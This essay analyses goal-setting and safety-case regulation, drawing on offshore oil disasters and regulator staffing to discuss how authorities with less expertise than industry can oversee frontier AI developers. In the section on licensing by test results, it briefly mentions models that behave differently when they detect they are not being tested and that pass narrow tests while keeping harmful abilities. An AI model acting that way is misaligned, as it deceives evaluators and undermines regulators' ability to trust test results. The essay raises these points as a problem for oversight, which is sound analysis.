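# Goal-setting AI regulation when the regulator knows less than the industry

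## What goal-setting rules ask a regulator to judge

Goal-setting regulation, sometimes called outcome-based regulation, is safety law that states the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. Britain and Norway have regulated offshore oil and gas this way for decades, and lawmakers have begun to do the same with artificial intelligence. It works only if someone outside the company can tell whether the company has achieved the result, but the regulator often knows less about the technology than the company does.

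Rules on oil wells show the difference between this approach and the older, more detailed one. To help prevent blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, *30 C.F.R. § 250.445* for years required companies drilling in American federal waters to have a "kelly valve installed below the swivel". A kelly valve is a shut-off valve in the string of drill pipe, and the swivel is the joint from which the turning pipe hangs. The successor rule, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 30. Mineral Resources § 30.250.736*, also requires the company to keep a wrench to fit each manual valve within easy reach of the crew. Under *Part IV Wells* of the British well regulations of 1996, the company must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that there can be "no unplanned escape of fluids from the well", and must provide "suitable" equipment to protect against blowouts,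 but the regulations name no valve.

To enforce the American rule, an inspector has to recognise a kelly valve, know where it belongs and look for the wrench. The British rule requires the inspector to judge what pressures the rock may hold, whether the steel lining and cement can withstand them, whether the equipment suits this particular well, and whether the company could reasonably have done more, and little of this is visible from the deck. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) reports a similar gap described by American officials. They said that checking a detailed technical rule took familiarity with the rulebook, but judging whether a company had found and controlled all its significant hazards took a strong understanding of offshore operations, which their agency had not required of many of its checklist inspectors. The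 National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) adds that an effective inspection of the second kind can take days, compared with hours for a checklist visit, and can need several inspectors with different skills.

### Means, ends and scope

The valve rule is prescriptive because it specifies the equipment, procedure or measurement a company must use. The British well rule is goal-setting. A third type, the management-based rule, requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. The main American example is the 2010 rule on safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). It requires offshore companies to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train staff and investigate incidents, but it sets no maximum accident rate.

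A general duty is the broadest kind of goal-setting rule. American employers, for instance, must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Such a duty specifies the harm to prevent but not the steps for preventing it, so it works mainly through penalties after something goes wrong.

People in the field use these labels loosely. The Transportation Research Board committee heard officials and companies apply "performance-based" both to limits on pollution and to rules requiring management systems. Many of its own members began the study wrongly believing that the management-system rules required particular safety results. The committee therefore sorted rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one component or the whole problem. The National Academies later filled in the same grid with offshore examples, shortened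 here.

| | Rules about means | Rules about ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: one component or step | Prescriptive rules, such as using a particular type of valve or inspecting on a fixed schedule | Performance rules, such as passing a shock test or being able to evacuate a rig within a set time |
| Broad scope: the whole system | Management-based rules, such as SEMS, and safety-case regulation as in the North Sea | General duties, liability for the cost of a spill, and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable |

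Some rules in the right-hand column are easier to enforce than others. For example, an inspector with a stopwatch can check an evacuation time. The bottom row is harder because no single test, short of the accident itself, can show whether a company has complied.

Safety-case regulation requires a company to argue in writing that its installation is safe enough. It is on the left, among the rules about means, although nearly everyone calls the British and Norwegian safety-case regimes goal-setting. The Transportation Research Board committee reasoned that an operator under such a regime complies if its risk analysis and plans are sound and it carries them out. A run of accidents would not in itself break the rule, but it could lead the regulator to investigate whether the analysis had been rigorous.

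*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) recounts that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, recommended both a safety case for every installation and goal-setting regulations to replace the prescriptive ones. Because he recommended them together, lawyers and officials came to call the whole package "goal-setting". The British regulator's enforcement circular, HSE's *The offshore installations and wells (design and construction etc) regulations 1996*, applies the term to the duties on owners and operators to keep an installation sound.

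The committee's classification fits the safety case better than it fits the regime as a whole, because the well rule does state an end. But the difference is narrower than it looks, because the rule requires companies to meet that end only "so far as is reasonably practicable". An escape of gas does not by itself show that the company broke the rule. The inspector still has to judge what else the company could have done, which means examining its analysis and the measures it chose.

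### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, written by the company to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Offshore, the system is usually one platform or drilling rig. Paterson lists four things that the first British regulations, in 1992, required the operator to demonstrate: that its management system was adequate to comply with the law, that it had adequate arrangements for auditing and reporting, that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it had evaluated the risks and reduced them to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Cullen had also wanted each case to show that the crew would have a temporary refuge in an emergency and a way off the installation. The current version is the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*.

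For a gas leak, for example, the argument would cover where gas could escape, how likely it is to ignite, how many people are nearby, what detectors, shutdown valves and firewalls are in place, and who maintains them. Much of the early work used quantified risk assessment, which puts numbers on each step and often needed outside specialists. The regulator later urged companies to reserve it for complex, high-risk problems and to make their own managers, not consultants, responsible for the assessment.

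Britain's Health and Safety Executive must accept the safety case before the installation may operate. In accepting it, the regulator judges that the company has made its argument adequately. This does not transfer responsibility for safety to the regulator, and Cullen was emphatic that the operator remained responsible for day-to-day safety. The operator must go back to the regulator if it changes the case materially, and the 1992 regulations also required a fresh submission every three years. In 2005 the government replaced that requirement with a thorough review every five years, partly because each resubmission seemed to yield less than the last.

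An operator could also commit a crime under the 1992 regulations by departing from the health and safety procedures in its own safety case. In effect, the company writes a detailed rulebook for one installation, and the regulator can enforce it after accepting it. An inspector can then check many of its details as easily as a kelly valve. Before accepting the rulebook, someone at the regulator has to make the hard judgement of whether those details are the right ones.

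Officials measure the case against a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As the Transportation Research Board defines it, a company must keep reducing a risk until it can demonstrate that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a safety measure when it costs less than the harm it would prevent. ALARP also requires measures that cost more than that harm, unless the difference is gross, so a company might have to spend £3 million to prevent harm worth £2 million. The definition doesn't specify how large the difference must be to count as gross.

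B is the hardest term for a regulator to check. It depends on how much the measure would reduce the probability of an accident, multiplied by the damage the accident would do. Rare disasters provide little experience for calculating that probability, and the estimate generally comes from the company's own engineers or their consultants. A regulator who cannot challenge the estimate can check little more than the arithmetic.

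### What the company knows and the regulator does not

A company knows more about its own risks and conduct than its regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. Paterson describes a British government that knew much less than the oil industry in the 1960s and had no realistic hope of keeping up with the technology after that. At first the minister instructed companies to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of practice. Officials then began writing detailed rules of their own, and the full set of eleven took from 1972 to 1980. The rules on well control came last, after some of the large platforms had begun producing oil. Lack of expertise therefore also hampers a regulator that writes prescriptive rules, but at the drafting stage instead of at the inspection.

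Shared uncertainty is a separate problem from information asymmetry, in which a company knows, for example, that it has postponed maintenance on a valve and the regulator may not. Neither of them may know how a deep reservoir will behave when the drill first reaches it, so disclosure by the company would not help.

Regulators have two main tools for dealing with how much less they know than the companies they oversee. An audit is a planned review of a company's management system, mostly through documents and interviews. Verification is a direct check that actual conditions match what the company has said. For example, an auditor reads the maintenance plan and asks the supervisor how the crew follows it, while someone doing verification has a valve closed and measures whether it leaks. An audit can reveal an organisation-wide weakness that testing individual valves might never find, but a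 company with good paperwork can pass an audit even if its valves are faulty.

Norway changed its approach after the Alexander Kielland accommodation rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. According to the Norwegian government's white paper *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, the authorities moved gradually from extensive, detailed verification to supervising how companies follow up their own work. They still verify, usually on points raised in a review of the management system. In 2017 the regulator carried out 189 audits and verifications and issued nine orders. The published figure combines audits and verifications, so it doesn't show how often anyone tested the equipment.

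### The four offshore regimes

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates through goal-setting duties and a safety case, which it must accept before an installation can operate.

Norway's regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024. Most of its rules are "functional requirements", the Norwegian term for goal-setting rules. Companies need its consent at important stages such as exploration drilling, but the Norwegian government describes that consent as an expression of confidence in the operator, not an approval.

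The American regulator is the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* created it in July 2026 by merging the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) with the bureau that leases the seabed. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that critics called the merger a reversal of reforms made after 2010. The existing rules remain in force. Most of them are prescriptive, but they also include the management-based SEMS rule and a few general duties.

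In Australia, a company cannot operate an offshore facility until the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has accepted a safety case for it. The National Academies count Australia among the countries whose offshore regulators prefer management-based rules.

The British and American offshore regimes were still largely prescriptive at the time of their worst known accidents, Piper Alpha and the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Britain's Parliament had passed a goal-setting workplace safety law in 1974, but ministers extended it offshore only in part and kept the detailed rules alongside it. Neither accident can therefore count as a straightforward failure of goal-setting rules. Australia had already moved towards such rules by the time of its Montara blowout in 2009, so that case is a closer test.

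### The counterparts in AI

The AI counterpart of the oil company is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The closest equivalent of a pressure test is a model evaluation, a set of trials that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The broad goal comes from a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, like the one the European Union's AI Act places on developers of the most powerful models. AI has few equivalents of the kelly valve, a part whose presence an inspector can confirm and whose effect engineers have long understood.

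The usual argument for goal-setting rules in a fast-changing technology is that companies can adopt better methods as they appear, without waiting for officials to rewrite a specification. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) sets out this argument alongside the objections. Goal-setting rules also make companies, which usually know the technology best, think through the consequences of what they do.

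## Theory: how a gap in expertise changes which rules work

Goal-setting rules spare a regulator from updating a rulebook as the technology changes, but they shift the need for expertise from writing the rules to judging whether each company meets them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the industry.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that which type of rule is likely to work depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about and how similar the companies are. If officials can measure the result cheaply, as they can with many factory emissions, they can set a limit and leave the method to the company. If the companies use much the same technology and it changes slowly, officials can identify a good method and require it everywhere. When results are hard to measure and companies differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong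 case for management-based rules, which make each company analyse and control its own risks.

Deep-water drilling fits that last description, because blowouts are too rare to measure safety from year to year and no two wells are quite alike. Frontier AI probably fits it too, since the technology changes with each generation of models. But Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that companies' advantage in knowledge is also largest under these conditions. Under their theory, management-based rules suit the industries in which a regulator will find it hardest to tell a good plan from a bad one.

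### What the regulator has to be able to judge

Coglianese and Lazer model a company that decides first whether to pay for a study of its risks, and then whether to carry out what the study recommends. In one of their examples, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million. On average the study is worth $100,000, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator would make the company fix for $2 million, that possibility costs the company $200,000 on average. The study is then worth minus $100,000, and the company does better without it.

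A regulator that only holds companies to the plans they write therefore gives them a reason to write plans that commit them to little. It also has to enforce the planning itself, by judging whether each company looked hard enough. Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most often lack enough reason of their own either to plan or to carry out the plan. In that case, the regulator needs access to the company's data, staff who can tell whether the plan follows from the data, and a way to check that the company has done what it planned.

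A less capable regulator is sometimes enough. Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the planned projects anyway, presumably because these saved money. But the effect may not last. Research by Lori Bennear on Massachusetts and 13 other states with similar laws found that planning cut toxic releases by 30%, but only for the first six years (cited in Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, *Regulation under Uncertainty*, 2015). *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005) also warned that the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for governments to rely mainly on such strategies to protect the environment.

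American food inspection is a harder test, because a meat plant has less to gain from finding its own contamination. Department of Agriculture inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell. In 1996 the department began requiring plants to work out where microbes could get into the meat, set limits at those points and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer describe a 2002 report by congressional auditors on how this worked. Although the department already had inspectors in every plant, the auditors found that they could check whether a plant followed its plan, but typically lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans.

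The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees fish processors under a similar rule, visited them only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it. More visits might have helped with fish, but they would have done little for meat, where inspectors were already present every day and lacked the knowledge to evaluate the plans.

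Regulators sometimes adapt the rule to the staff they have. The Transportation Research Board compared two documents that the American pipeline safety agency wrote for inspecting companies' risk management programmes. In a 132-page manual, the agency tells its own auditors, who review long-distance gas pipelines, to examine records and interview staff. It gave state inspectors, whose ability varies, an 11-page form of mostly yes-or-no questions for reviewing local gas networks. One question is whether the operator has "demonstrated an understanding of its system", which an inspector can answer without understanding the system. The requirements for local networks are also simpler, which explains some of the difference in length, but the board concluded that the agency apparently wrote the shorter form partly because it could not count on every state to carry out a detailed audit.

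The offshore regulators in Britain and Norway phased out checklist inspectors and hired engineers and other specialists, and their governments gave them the money and freedom to do it. This change did not necessarily let the state do less. Kringen (2019), in *Investing in Implementation*, found that public enforcement in Norway appears to have grown alongside companies' duties to police themselves.

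### Arguing about what a principle means

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines a similar problem in finance. Britain's Financial Services Authority was then moving from detailed rules towards broad principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly. Black argued that inspectors and company compliance staff need quite different skills under such principles than under detailed rules, because they have to negotiate and make judgements about quality.

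Principles are also harder to enforce against a company that resists. If the law fixes the size of a fire door, an inspector can settle a dispute by measuring the door. An inspector who says a company lacks "a safe system of work" has to persuade the company to accept that reading or win in a formal proceeding. Black thought regulators without political support might avoid such disputes. An inspector who knows less than the company's engineers has a further reason to avoid a dispute, since the engineers may be right.

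Companies cannot be sure what the regulator will accept either, so they may stick to methods that seem safe. Black describes how consultants sell similar compliance systems to one company after another, until a rule meant to allow many methods produces roughly one. Officials can also narrow the range of methods. The rules of London's junior stock market did not state how many of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. A regulator who finds it hard to assess an unfamiliar method has good reason to rely on rules of thumb like this, and companies then lose most of the flexibility that justified goal-setting.

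Black recommended adding detailed rules under the principles in some areas and using the principles to catch companies that exploit gaps in those rules. She did not conclude that governments should go back to detailed rules alone, because timid regulators can fail to enforce those too, and companies can follow their wording while defeating their purpose.

### What weak review does to a set of safety cases

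A hypothetical example shows the harm that weak judgement can do. Suppose companies submit 20 safety cases, of which 16 are sound and 4 are not. The reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, so on average they reject 1.6 and accept 14.4. The overall result then depends on how many of the 4 unsound cases they recognise.

| | Reviewers catch 30% of unsound cases | Reviewers catch 90% of unsound cases |
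|---|---|---|
| Sound cases accepted | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Unsound cases accepted | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| All cases accepted | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Unsound share of accepted cases | 2.8 ÷ 17.2 = 16% | 0.4 ÷ 14.8 = 3% |
| Sound share of rejected cases | 1.6 ÷ 2.8 = 57% | 1.6 ÷ 5.2 = 31% |

Without any review, 20% of the cases in force would be unsound. The weaker reviewers reduce that only to 16%, even though every company has completed the whole procedure and has a letter of acceptance. If these reviewers rejected unsound cases at the same 10% rate as sound ones, their review would be no better than random selection, and the share would stay at 20%.

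The last row of the table shows that when the weaker reviewers reject a case, they are wrong more often than right. This matters for enforcement because companies will learn it, and so will any tribunal that hears their appeals. The reviewers could respond by rejecting fewer cases, which would spare some sound ones but let through even more of the unsound ones.

The example assumes that the number of unsound cases does not depend on the quality of the review. In practice, companies would probably prepare a case more carefully if they expected an expert to read it, so the gap between good and bad reviewers may be wider than the table shows.

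### Why a large fine cannot replace detection

Governments often try to make up for weak inspection with heavy penalties. This approach relies on companies weighing the cost of complying against the likely cost of enforcement, and some do. Black reports that leading consulting firms advised financial companies to make this comparison, and she worried that it turned breaking the rules into one option among others.

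If complying with a rule costs a company €50 million and the fine for a breach is €600 million, a company that looks only at cost will comply when the chance of paying the fine exceeds 50 ÷ 600, or about 8%. Real companies also worry about accidents, lawsuits and their reputation, so many would comply even if the chance were lower.

Even an 8% chance of a fine can be hard to reach, because several things have to happen before a company pays. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of examining the right system, its staff have a 20% chance of recognising the breach, and the penalty has an 80% chance of surviving an appeal. The overall chance is then 8% and the expected fine is €48 million, which is slightly too little. The government could fix this by raising the fine to €625 million. But if the breach is so technical that the staff would recognise it only 2% of the time, the overall chance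 drops to 0.8% and the fine would have to be €6.25 billion. Laws usually cap fines well below that, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

A worse problem arises when officials cannot reliably tell a breach from compliance, because they will sometimes punish companies that complied. Suppose a company that breaks the rule has a 12% chance of a €600 million fine, and one that complies has an 8% chance. Breaking the rule costs €72 million on average. Complying costs €50 million plus an average of €48 million in mistaken fines, or €98 million. The company therefore saves money by breaking the rule, even though its 12% chance of a fine is well above the 8% that seemed enough to deter it.

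The deterrent is therefore the difference between a company's chance of being punished if it breaches the rule and its chance if it complies. Here the difference is four percentage points, so the fine would have to exceed €1.25 billion before complying became cheaper. If officials were equally likely to punish compliant and non-compliant companies, no fine, however large, would give a company a reason to comply. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the government can raise the expected penalty either by catching more breaches or by punishing them harder. This holds as long as the punishment falls on the companies that breached the rule, and identifying them takes expertise that the regulator is short of.

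Heavy fines also change how companies respond to rules. Black argues that companies under a punitive regime press for detailed rules, because these tell them exactly how to avoid punishment. The Transportation Research Board says that companies may set themselves easier targets if they fear harsh punishment for missing them.

### When the company does not know either

Everything so far assumes that someone at the company knows, or could find out, whether the plan is sound. In a study of Norwegian offshore regulation presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research, Sabel and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. The regulator then faces uncertainty that the company shares, instead of information asymmetry.

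In one of their examples, General Motors bought air bags from a supplier, and the air bags worked as designed. But they interacted unexpectedly with faulty ignition switches, which turned them off just as the car crashed. An official who had demanded every document about the air bags at the start would have learned that they worked.

Offshore wells can present the same difficulty, because an oil company, its drilling contractor and its specialist suppliers each understand part of the operation. Sabel and colleagues point to two near misses in Norway, at Snorre A in 2004 and Gullfaks in 2010, that arose from very similar failures to manage information within the operating company and between it and its suppliers.

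The two problems call for different remedies. If a company is hiding something, a regulator can punish false records, protect whistleblowers or take its own measurements. If nobody knows what the hazards are, the regulator has to get companies to search for them and to report small failures before they become large ones. Sabel and colleagues want each report to lead to a search for the underlying cause, a warning to others who might face the same hazard, and changes to the next design.

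Shared uncertainty also limits what better staff can achieve. In the safety-case illustration, the rise from 30% to 90% depended on an expert being able to recognise the flaws. If half the unsound cases rest on a mistake that the whole industry makes, even excellent reviewers may miss them. The threat of fines does not help much either, because a company cannot fix a hazard it has not found, and the $2 million repair model shows how the threat can discourage it from looking.

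### Can a regulator manage with less expertise than the industry?

Sabel and colleagues argue that uncertainty shrinks the company's advantage, because the company has less private knowledge to exploit and more reason to cooperate. The regulator may then not need to know as much as the company. It can compel disclosure, compare companies with one another and learn from incidents.

In American aviation, for example, airline employees have been able since 1997 to report departures from standard procedure with an assurance of lenient treatment. Neither senior managers nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would otherwise be likely to see these departures. A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA agrees on how to respond to each report, and the FAA decides if they cannot agree. The FAA official on the committee does not have to know more about flying than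 the crew does.

A regulator can compare practices across companies in a way that no single company can. Black notes that the Financial Services Authority could see practices at many firms, and that it published examples of good and poor ones so that firms could compare themselves with others. An official who could not design a good system might still notice that one company tests its equipment half as often as its competitors.

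Each of these advantages depends on conditions that goal-setting rules tend to weaken. Comparing companies works best when they are alike, but governments choose management-based rules largely because companies differ. If the companies all bought the same system from the same consultants, comparing them will not reveal a mistake they share.

Disclosure depends on what companies put in the record. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hazards a company can most safely leave out of its plan are often those that only its own experts could find. Incident reports are harder to suppress when employees can file them directly, but large companies may not want to reveal their techniques to competitors, and weaker ones may not want to expose their faults. General Motors discovered the link between its air bags and ignition switches a decade late because of failures in its internal system for detecting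 errors.

Someone at the regulator also has to read what the companies send, know which records to ask for, recognise when an answer does not follow from the data, and decide which of many small incidents might be the start of a large one. The opposing view is persuasive in that the regulator can know far less than the company about a particular well or model, but it is less persuasive as an argument for doing without specialists.

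### A formal result on enforceable AI rules

Economists suggest a different approach when a company knows more than its regulator. The regulator offers terms that only a compliant company would want to accept. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI and proves when it can work.

In their set-up, the regulator cannot look inside a provider's model and can only observe how it behaves on a sample of test data. The provider knows what pattern of results its model tends to produce, which they call its evidence distribution. To enter the market it pays a fee, C, and chooses a licence from a list. The licence limits how much the provider can earn according to its test results, up to a maximum, R. The regulator wants a list with two properties:

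- no provider that breaks the rule can expect to earn more than C from any licence on the list;
- every provider that meets the rule can find at least one licence from which it expects to earn more than C.

If the list has both, bad providers choose to stay out and good ones come in. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can draw up such a list if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed and convex set. "Closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that any random mixture of distributions that break the rule also breaks it.

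The second condition causes the trouble. Suppose a rule requires a model to be right at least 75% of the time for men and at least 75% of the time for women. One model is right for 95% of men and 60% of women, and another is right for 60% of men and 95% of women. Both models fail, but a provider that picks one of the two at random for each query is right 77.5% of the time for each group and passes.

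The expected value of any licence to the provider that mixes is the average of its values to the other two providers. If that average is more than the fee, at least one of the two values is too. The regulator therefore cannot make entry worthwhile for the provider that mixes without also making it worthwhile for at least one provider whose model fails. It must either let in a provider it meant to exclude or shut out one that meets the rule as written.

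Many ordinary-looking regulations have this weakness. A checklist that a provider must pass in full has it even if the regulator could enforce each item perfectly on its own, because the set of providers that fail at least one item is usually not convex. Singh and colleagues suggest either treating all mixtures of failing models as failures, which excludes some compliant providers, or choosing a different measure, such as a weighted average across groups. The second option can change what the rule protects. With equal numbers of men and women, the model that was right for 95% of men and 60% of women averages 77.5%, so it would pass an average-based version of the 75% rule.

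The result is also closely linked to hypothesis testing, the statistical method for deciding whether data are strong enough to reject a starting assumption. Here the starting assumption is that the provider does not comply, so the provider bears the burden of proof. If passing the test earns R and failing earns nothing, a non-compliant provider will want to apply whenever its chance of passing by mistake exceeds C ÷ R. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues set the fee at 15 and the maximum at 250, which would put the limit at 6% for a simple pass-or-fail test. Compliant providers must pass more often than that, or they will stay away too.

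The same arithmetic applies to the reviewers in the safety-case illustration. Reviewers who catch 30% of unsound cases let 70% through, so submitting an unsound case is worthwhile unless applying costs more than 70% of what acceptance is worth. If reviewers catch 90%, that threshold falls to 10%. Weak review can therefore encourage companies to submit unsound cases, as well as fail to catch them.

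Singh and colleagues tested the approach on a standard set of bird pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. They compared a model that had learned to rely heavily on the background with one trained to rely on it less. As test results accumulated, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first never earned back its fee. In a simulated fairness test, providers had to keep the gap between two groups below 0.6. The method kept out providers that broke the limit, but it could also discourage one whose true gap was 0.5, because it used an imperfect estimate of the gap.

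This approach appeals to a regulator short of expertise because the regulator does not have to understand how a model works. But it does have to define non-compliance in terms of test results before the proof can start. Accuracy on bird pictures is easy to define, but it is much harder to turn into a set of distributions whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, or would behave differently if it detected that it was not being tested. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen definition could make weak standards look legitimate, and that developers can satisfy narrow tests while their models keep harmful abilities.

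They also assume that providers act alone and care only about their expected earnings. A provider that is overconfident or willing to gamble might enter anyway, and the licences do not physically stop it from releasing a model. The fees and the cost of producing evidence could favour large companies over small ones. The regulator would also need unusual legal powers to tie a company's earnings or penalties to its test results.

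## What accident inquiries found about the regulators

The paperwork for an approved plan usually looks the same whether or not the regulator could tell if the plan was sound. A public inquiry can find out how the regulator reached its decision, because it can make officials hand over their files and explain what they read, asked and understood. The inquiries into the Piper Alpha, Macondo and Montara accidents all criticised the regulator as well as the company, but they did not all find the same fault.

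### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, run by Occidental. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in its gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised Lord Cullen's report on the disaster for the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management control at Occidental, where senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

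The rules were mostly detailed, and the Department of Energy enforced them by inspecting a sample of a platform's equipment and procedures and judging the whole installation from it. Its inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) quotes Cullen's verdict that, even allowing for the sampling, these inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed several clear-cut deficiencies that came out in evidence at the inquiry.

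Some of the failures on the night were simple. Frank Dobson, replying to Wakeham for the opposition, said that the automatic fire pumps were on manual control and that life rafts would not inflate. An inspector needs little engineering knowledge to see how a switch is set, although the pumps may have been on automatic during the visits.

A weakness in Occidental's permit-to-work system was harder to see. Such a system is meant to stop one crew from starting equipment that another crew has taken out of service. The department had investigated an earlier fatal accident in which Occidental's system broke down, and the company was prosecuted and fined. Dobson said that Occidental did not change its arrangements afterwards. The department therefore had reason to look closely at the system before the disaster, but an inspector who samples equipment can easily miss that crews are not following a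 procedure that looks complete on paper. According to Wakeham, Cullen thought the department had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

Cullen also found that the department had too few inspectors and had trained, guided and led them inadequately. Dobson said that there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in the department's safety section were vacant. In a later Commons debate on 10 December 1990, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Gavin Strang said that half the inspectors' posts had been vacant at the time of the disaster, and more than a third at the start of 1990. Dobson's figure is about a fifth, perhaps because he counted the whole section and Strang counted only inspectors. Both men were attacking the government, but the ministers who replied did not dispute their figures.

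The junior energy minister, Colin Moynihan, answered Strang that the complement of inspectors, meaning the number of posts, had risen from 21 in 1977 to 60 in November 1990. He added that the government had given inspectors a 23% pay rise to help fill the vacancies, and that outside certifying authorities also contributed technical staff time. Because the complement includes vacant posts, it does not show how many inspectors were working.

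It is hard to say how much each of these weaknesses contributed. Filling every post would have allowed more visits, but inspectors using the same method would still have sampled equipment without examining how the company was run.

### Britain's rebuilt inspectorate

In 1980, ten years before Cullen reported, a committee chaired by J. H. Burgoyne had recommended goal-setting rules and a single agency to enforce them, although most of its members wanted to leave safety with the Department of Energy. Cullen on balance recommended moving responsibility for safety to the HSE, in a separate division with its own specialist inspectors.

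The new division took over in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, according to its chief executive's conference paper, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992). The others included scientific, technical, research, policy and administrative staff. The division aimed for about 400 staff by April 1994, and the government had promised to raise spending from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

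By Dobson's figures, the old department had one field inspector for every 27 installations. If the number of installations was unchanged, the new division, with 108 inspectors, would have had one for every two installations. The real improvement was probably smaller, because Dobson counted only full-time field inspectors and some of the 108 may have done mostly desk work.

The inspectors' work changed too. In a March 1991 debate (Hansard, 1991), Wakeham said that the regulator should "probe the adequacy of the assessments and the controls", audit the company's own monitoring and test the actual results. He said the government was expanding inspectors' training and strengthening their ability to assess how companies managed safety. Scottish MPs wanted the division based in Aberdeen, close to the industry. The chairman of the commission that oversaw the HSE accepted that Aberdeen needed many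 more staff, but warned that moving everyone there at once would cause serious difficulties.

Much of this recruitment came before the new rules: the division had more than doubled its staff a year before they took effect. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the government made the regulations in November 1992, brought them into force on 31 May 1993, and gave companies until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted.

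Barrell also had to settle how much companies could negotiate. Some complained that the draft guidance on temporary refuges for the crew was too prescriptive. He replied that the HSE would be flexible if a company made a convincing case for its own arrangements. But he rejected the suggestion that there should be no minimum standards and everything should be negotiable case by case.

The effect of the new inspectorate is difficult to separate from the shock of the disaster. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for the HSE's evaluation. Nine companies said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The HSE estimated that the industry would have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, far more than the government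 was spending on the regulator.

### Macondo

BP's Macondo well, under about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out on 20 April 2010 while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to leave it until BP was ready to start production. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists 11 deaths and 17 injuries. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), was a forerunner of BSEE and had mostly prescriptive rules.

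One of these rules required companies leaving a well temporarily to seal it with a cement plug, normally no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to set its plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, according to Chapter 4 of the report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the accident.

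The depth mattered because the weight of the heavy drilling mud in the well helps hold back oil and gas. BP preferred to set its plugs in seawater, because mud can contaminate the cement, so the crew first had to replace the mud with seawater down to the depth of the plug. An investigation summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* found no evidence that BP had evaluated the risk of removing 3,300 feet of mud.

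As a rough calculation, suppose the mud weighs 14 pounds per gallon and the seawater 8.6. Replacing each foot of mud with seawater then lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 0.28 pounds per square inch (0.052 × 5.4). Replacing 1,000 feet of mud below the seabed would lower it by about 280 pounds per square inch, and replacing 3,300 feet by about 930. The well would then depend much more on sound cement at the bottom.

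An inspector could have enforced the 1,000-foot limit by measuring the plug's depth. But MMS could also approve an alternative if it was at least as safe as the standard method. Once BP asked for an exception, the official had to judge whether this particular well would be as safe with the deeper plug, which is the kind of judgement a goal-setting rule requires. Prescriptive rules often need such exceptions because no rulebook fits every well, so a regulator with detailed rules still needs people who can make these judgements.

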